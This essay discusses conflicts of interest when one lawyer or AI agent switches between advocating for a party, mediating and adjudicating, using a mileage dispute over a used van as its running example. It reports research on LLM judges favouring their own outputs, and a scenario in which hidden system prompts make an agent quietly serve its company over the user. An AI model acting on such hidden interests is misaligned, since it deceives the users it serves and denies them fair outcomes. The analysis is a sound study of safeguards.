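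The legal scholar Geoffrey Hazard defended the role of "counsel for the situation" in 1978. He argued that a lawyer whom everyone trusts can find terms that suit a whole family or business, at less cost than several lawyers fighting each other. John Frank had defended much of Brandeis's conduct in 1965, but he advised lawyers never to take on the role. Lennox might have lost his business no matter who advised him, but he didn't know that he lacked a lawyer of his own.

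In 1983 the American Bar Association adopted a rule for lawyers who act as intermediaries between their clients. The lawyer had to withdraw if any client asked, and could not then represent any of them in that matter. The association deleted the rule in 2002 and now covers the subject mainly in its comments on Rule 1.7.

### When the mediator becomes the judge

In med-arb, one person mediates a dispute and, if the parties don't settle, decides it as an arbitrator. This saves time because the arbitrator already knows the case, and it guarantees a result. It also creates problems that neither mediation nor arbitration has alone.

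In the mileage dispute, the seller might tell a mediator in private that they would pay $1,500 to settle, and the buyer might admit they would take $600. A mediator can use both figures to find a settlement. An arbitrator should ignore them, because people pay to avoid hearings even when they owe nothing. But an arbitrator who has heard them may find it hard to award nothing, and neither party can respond to what the other said in private. If the parties foresee this, they will be less candid, and mediation will be less likely to succeed.

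The mediator's opinions also carry more weight when the mediator will be the judge, because they are much harder to doubt than an ordinary mediator's prediction of what some judge will do. A seller who thinks there is a 40% chance of owing $2,000 would pay up to $800 to settle, leaving aside the cost of a hearing. If the mediator remarks that the buyer's evidence looks strong, and the seller then puts the chance at 80%, the seller will pay up to $1,600.

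This pressure may have some benefits. In a 1987 field experiment at a community dispute centre, Neil McGillicuddy and colleagues found that people were less hostile and did more to solve the problem when their mediator could later arbitrate than when they had mediation alone. Results fell in between when a different person would arbitrate. But people may simply behave better in front of someone who could later judge them, without being more candid.

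A 2011 Hong Kong case, Gao Haiyan v. Keeneye, shows how bad informal switching between roles can look. During an arbitration in Xi'an, an arbitrator and an official of the arbitration commission took someone connected with one side to dinner at a hotel and suggested that side pay 250 million yuan to settle. That side refused and then lost the arbitration. A Hong Kong judge declined to enforce the award because of apparent bias. The appeal court reversed that ruling, partly because the losing side had continued the arbitration without complaining properly.

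When an arbitrator tries to mediate a dispute and fails, Hong Kong law requires the arbitrator, on resuming the arbitration, to tell all the parties any confidential information from the mediation that the arbitrator considers material. The parties can then respond to it, but anyone who knows the rule has a reason to tell the mediator less.

Another solution is to reverse the order. The arbitrator hears the case, seals a decision in an envelope and then mediates, opening the envelope only if the parties fail to settle. Secrets from the mediation therefore can't affect the decision. In a 2002 laboratory experiment, Donald Conlon and colleagues found that people settled more often under this procedure than under med-arb, and on terms with greater joint value. This procedure costs more with humans, because someone must decide even the cases that settle. An AI could make the extra decisions at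 little cost, and a separate copy of the model could mediate without knowing what was in the envelope.

### How taking a side distorts judgment

An advocate who learned no secrets may still make a poor judge, because arguing for one side changes how people see a case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Before bargaining, they guessed how much a judge who read the same pages had awarded, and good guesses earned a reward. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each student $5,000 in imaginary legal fees.

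The judge had awarded $30,560. In the standard version, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. The students also disagreed about what was fair. In a 1993 experiment with this case, plaintiffs' idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher on average than defendants'.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. In a 1995 experiment that supports this explanation, 28% of pairs failed to settle when students learned their role before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Most of the bias seems to come from reading the evidence as a partisan, so it might well persist after the reader's partisan role ends.

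Warning people about the bias didn't help, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, reducing the gap between the two sides' guesses to $4,676 and the failure rate to 4%. The participants were students working on one simulated case, but Babcock and colleagues cite evidence that experienced negotiators and trial lawyers are biased too.

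Bias from playing a partisan role can persist after the role ends. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) found that people who had played a prosecutor or defence lawyer still leaned towards their old side when predicting the court's ruling, even though they had given up the role and were paid for accuracy.

Lawyers face a version of this problem even when they serve only one client. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of a lawyer who exaggerates the client's chances to the other side, then must advise the client objectively on a settlement offer. If the van seller's agent has spent an hour insisting that the buyer's claim is hopeless, the seller should be wary of its advice to reject a $500 compromise.

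### Do language models keep leaning towards their old side?

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin, then rate him. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge, but its ratings were still about two standard deviations higher after a favourable essay than after a critical one. The effect grew when the instructions appeared to let the model choose which essay to write. Lehr and colleagues compare this to people's wish to seem consistent. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since a model produces each answer by continuing the preceding text, which here included a one-sided essay.

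Removing the model's own messages is a stronger test of this explanation. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models play Korean citizens debating policy questions. When agents opened by arguing for a side the researchers had assigned, 0% to 22% switched sides by the end, depending on the model. When the researchers deleted each agent's own messages from the transcript and asked for its view again, 26% to 60% chose the other side. In a separate run with GPT-6-sol, deleting the agent's own messages raised switching from 0% to 47%, while deleting an ally's messages changed nothing.

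Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found something similar for factual questions in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answers about the latitude of cities 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. This attachment to its first answer largely disappeared when the researchers credited that answer to another model. The models they tested also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. A model that had argued for the seller might therefore defend the seller's case stubbornly until the buyer objects, then give way too easily.

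Models don't always defend their earlier decisions. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) found that models usually dropped failing investments, whether or not they had made them, and persisted only under particular conditions. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, models with a personal stake in how resources were divided sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share.

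None of these experiments had a model argue a legal case and then decide it. The policy questions had no correct answer, so an agent that switched sides did not necessarily judge better. Still, letting an agent adjudicate in the same conversation where it had argued for one party would be risky, and starting a new conversation takes almost no effort.

### Four meanings of "the same system"

Two AI agents can be "the same system" in several ways, and each calls for a different kind of separation.

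| What the two agents share | What can carry over | What separation achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation | Secrets, and the pull of the model's own arguments | A new conversation removes both | Anything saved elsewhere |
| Stored memory | Notes, files and user profiles | Separate storage stops the leaks | The model's biases and blind spots |
| An underlying model | Biases, errors and a liking for its own style | A different model reduces favouritism | Errors common to many models |
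| A provider | Hidden instructions and commercial interests | An independent provider removes this company's interest | The new provider's interests |

The same provider needn't mean the same model. Two rival marketplaces can license one model, and one marketplace can use models from several developers.

**Memory.** Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so a new agent that reads them still starts with information from the earlier work. Even notes without secrets can be misleading. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models summarise 200 Swiss court rulings in different roles. On a scale from 0 to 10 for biased omissions, one model's summaries for defence lawyers and private parties' lawyers scored about 0.5 points higher than its summaries for judges, which averaged 6.5. The gap is modest, and the instructions for the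 lawyers' summaries asked for arguments that would help a client. But an AI adjudicator that relied on such a summary would miss whatever the summary left out, so it should read the original records.

A marketplace could test whether a seller's private information leaks to the AI mediator. It could store a minimum price of $12,000 in the memory of the seller's agent, ask the mediator several times to propose a price, then change the stored figure to $14,000 and ask again. If the proposals rose, the mediator would be getting information it shouldn't have.

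Two copies of a model can disagree sharply when they have different jobs. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), Prasad and Nguyen had ten models debate policy and privately estimate their chances of winning. When a model debated an identical copy, the average estimate on each side rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, although the two sides' chances can't total more than 100%. Even when the models were told that their chances were exactly 50%, their estimates rose to 57.1%. This is some evidence against the worry that identical copies would quietly agree with each other, but they could still have the same blind spots.

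An AI judge may also favor arguments written by its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding who wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-6-sol rated the reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other developers gave it 1.95. Two people who graded a sample disagreed widely, with averages of 1.36 and 2.39, but both averages were below GPT-6-sol's rating of itself.

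The preference can extend to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges favoured their own model family even though they never graded their own text. It cites research linking such preferences to familiarity, which might explain why hiding names has so little effect. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that judges were slightly more lenient towards their own family across 7,489 decisions.

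Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, but a Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.78%. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a judge running on the same model as the writer never gained more from reading the text than a judge from another family did. That experiment measured how well judges could extract information, though, not which argument they preferred.

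A judge that often sides with agents using its own model may be right to do so, if that model argues well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore separates deserved credit from undeserved credit. In 100 hypothetical mileage disputes, the sellers' agents use the judge's model, and 60 sellers deserve to win. If the judge finds for 57 of those 60 and for 12 of the other 40, sellers win 69 cases, nine more than they should. But 12 buyers wrongly lose, and the total partly hides those errors because three sellers also wrongly lose.

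If both parties' agents use the judge's model, the favouritism should roughly cancel out. It is most unfair to a buyer who writes their own complaint. In 2025 Walter Laurito and colleagues found that models choosing between products, research papers or films tended to prefer those a language model had described to those a person had described. A tribunal could have an AI rewrite both parties' arguments in the same style, as long as each party could correct the new version.

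Using a different model for each role is a good precaution, but it doesn't make the models' mistakes independent. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that, in one large set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared eight models with three human examiners on 15 grading decisions from a Thai bar exam. The models agreed with one another more than the examiners did (0.57 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement). None of the models shared the reading of the examiner who disagreed with the other two. The models may have been right, but a second model is a less independent check than a second person would be.

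### The company behind both agents

Even completely separate agents may answer to the same company. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a shopper who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within budget, so the shopper has no reason to complain and never learns about the cheaper offer. The company can arrange this through a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user usually can't see.

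The van's marketplace might do something similar when acting as a neutral. If the seller's garage sells 50 vans a year through it and pays $700 in commission on each, the marketplace earns $35,000 a year from the garage and far less from the buyer. In a dispute over $2,000, the marketplace could quietly tell its mediator to keep regular sellers happy. Starting a new conversation wouldn't help, because each new copy of the mediator would receive the same instruction.

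Fiduciary law, which governs people who must act for someone else's benefit, has a rule for such conflicts. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies it to companies that develop AI assistants. A company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its judgment, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. A trustee who invests trust money in a business she profits from has breached her duty even if the investment does well. On this view, a buyer wouldn't have to prove that the marketplace's interest had changed the result.

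Lange's argument concerns assistants that people come to rely on over time, so it fits a seller's regular agent better than a mediator used once. The three steps are still useful for the marketplace. It could eliminate the hidden instruction. It would still have an interest in keeping the garage as a customer, which it could try to neutralise by letting an outside body choose the model, inspect its instructions and test its decisions. If nobody outside could check these things, the marketplace should send disputes to an independent tribunal.

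The conflict is harder to neutralise if the company trains the model on results that the company profits from. Lange notes that developers of commercial assistants may also use their measure of user engagement as a training target. If the marketplace rewarded its mediator whenever sellers renewed their accounts, the mediator could learn to favour sellers without any written instruction.

The model's developer may supply both parties' agents and the tribunal's, but it usually gains almost nothing from who wins a $2,000 dispute. Under the American Bar Association's Rule 1.10, one lawyer's conflict normally extends to the whole firm, so two partners can't represent opposing clients in court. But partners share profits, files and conversations, and separate copies of a model needn't share any of these. The comparison is closer when the developer is itself a party. If a buyer sued the developer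 over a faulty AI agent, the developer's own model shouldn't decide the case, especially since *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models' preference for themselves depended on which model they had been told they were.

### Two switches in the mileage dispute

After the buyer complains, the seller asks their agent to draft a reply. The seller mentions that a previous owner replaced the dashboard, and says they never quite trusted the mileage reading. The marketplace then appoints the same agent to decide the claim, and the agent still has access to that conversation.

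This switch should be forbidden. The agent would have to either betray a confidence by using the seller's remark or decide the case while ignoring a fact that could win it for the buyer. The buyer's consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the buyer can't judge the risk without knowing what the agent knows, and the agent can't reveal that without the seller's permission. Even if the seller had revealed nothing, the agent would still have access to its own arguments for the seller.

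Suppose both parties give the marketplace's AI mediator their private figures, $1,500 and $600, but don't reach a settlement. The marketplace then offers them a choice between an AI and a human arbitrator, and both choose the AI. The marketplace starts a new conversation with a different developer's model and blocks that model's access to the mediation records. The new model receives only the contract, the service records and each party's written argument, all of which both parties have seen. Either party can appeal the decision to a human.

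This switch should be allowed if outsiders can inspect the marketplace's instructions. The marketplace has moved from mediating to adjudicating without passing the private figures to the adjudicator. If the evidence shows that the seller owes nothing, the adjudicator can award $0, unaware that the seller would have paid $1,500. Having the mediator adjudicate in the same conversation would have been quicker, but it would have brought back every weakness of med-arb.

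### Conditions for a switch

Before any switch, the provider should disclose which roles it has played in the dispute, which models it used, who pays it and which records the new agent can see. People often don't read such notices, and disclosure can make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and that the people they advised did not discount it enough. Nobody knows whether disclosure would make AI advisers more biased, but their users might also fail to discount the advice enough. A notice about the marketplace's commission therefore can't replace removing the conflict.

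Both parties should also consent after the dispute has begun, and either should be able to refuse without losing access to a decision. If a human arbitrator costs too much for a $50 claim, the buyer may have no real choice. Even then, an imperfect AI neutral may be better than nothing, and adults should be free to accept one. But some conflicts of interest are too serious for consent to resolve, such as when the adjudicator is also arguing for the seller.

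The new agent should receive only information that both parties have had a chance to answer. This gives up the main attraction of med-arb, a decision-maker who already knows the case, but an AI can read a hundred pages in minutes. More seriously, the adjudicator may miss the truth because it will never hear what the seller admitted in private. Human mediation has the same drawback, and without confidentiality the seller would probably have admitted nothing. The parties can't see whether the provider separated the records, so someone independent needs access to the logs.

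An agent that has served as a neutral should not return to represent either party in the same dispute. If the seller's agent became a mediator, learned that the buyer would pay $600, and went back to the seller, the seller could use that figure against the buyer. A fresh copy of the model without the mediation records would mostly avoid this problem, so the ban should cover the conversation and its records, not every copy of the model. But a provider that sells advocacy also has a reason to want mediation to fail. Its mediator could end an unsuccessful session by offering to represent the seller at the hearing for $30, whereas a settlement would earn the provider nothing extra. Banning the provider from selling advocacy to either party in a dispute it has mediated would remove that incentive.

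Such a ban could be hard on a seller whose usual assistant comes from the same company as the mediator. The seller shouldn't have to give up an agent that knows the van's history and the earlier negotiations. Choosing a different company's mediator at the start is much easier, because a mediator doesn't need to have worked with either party before.
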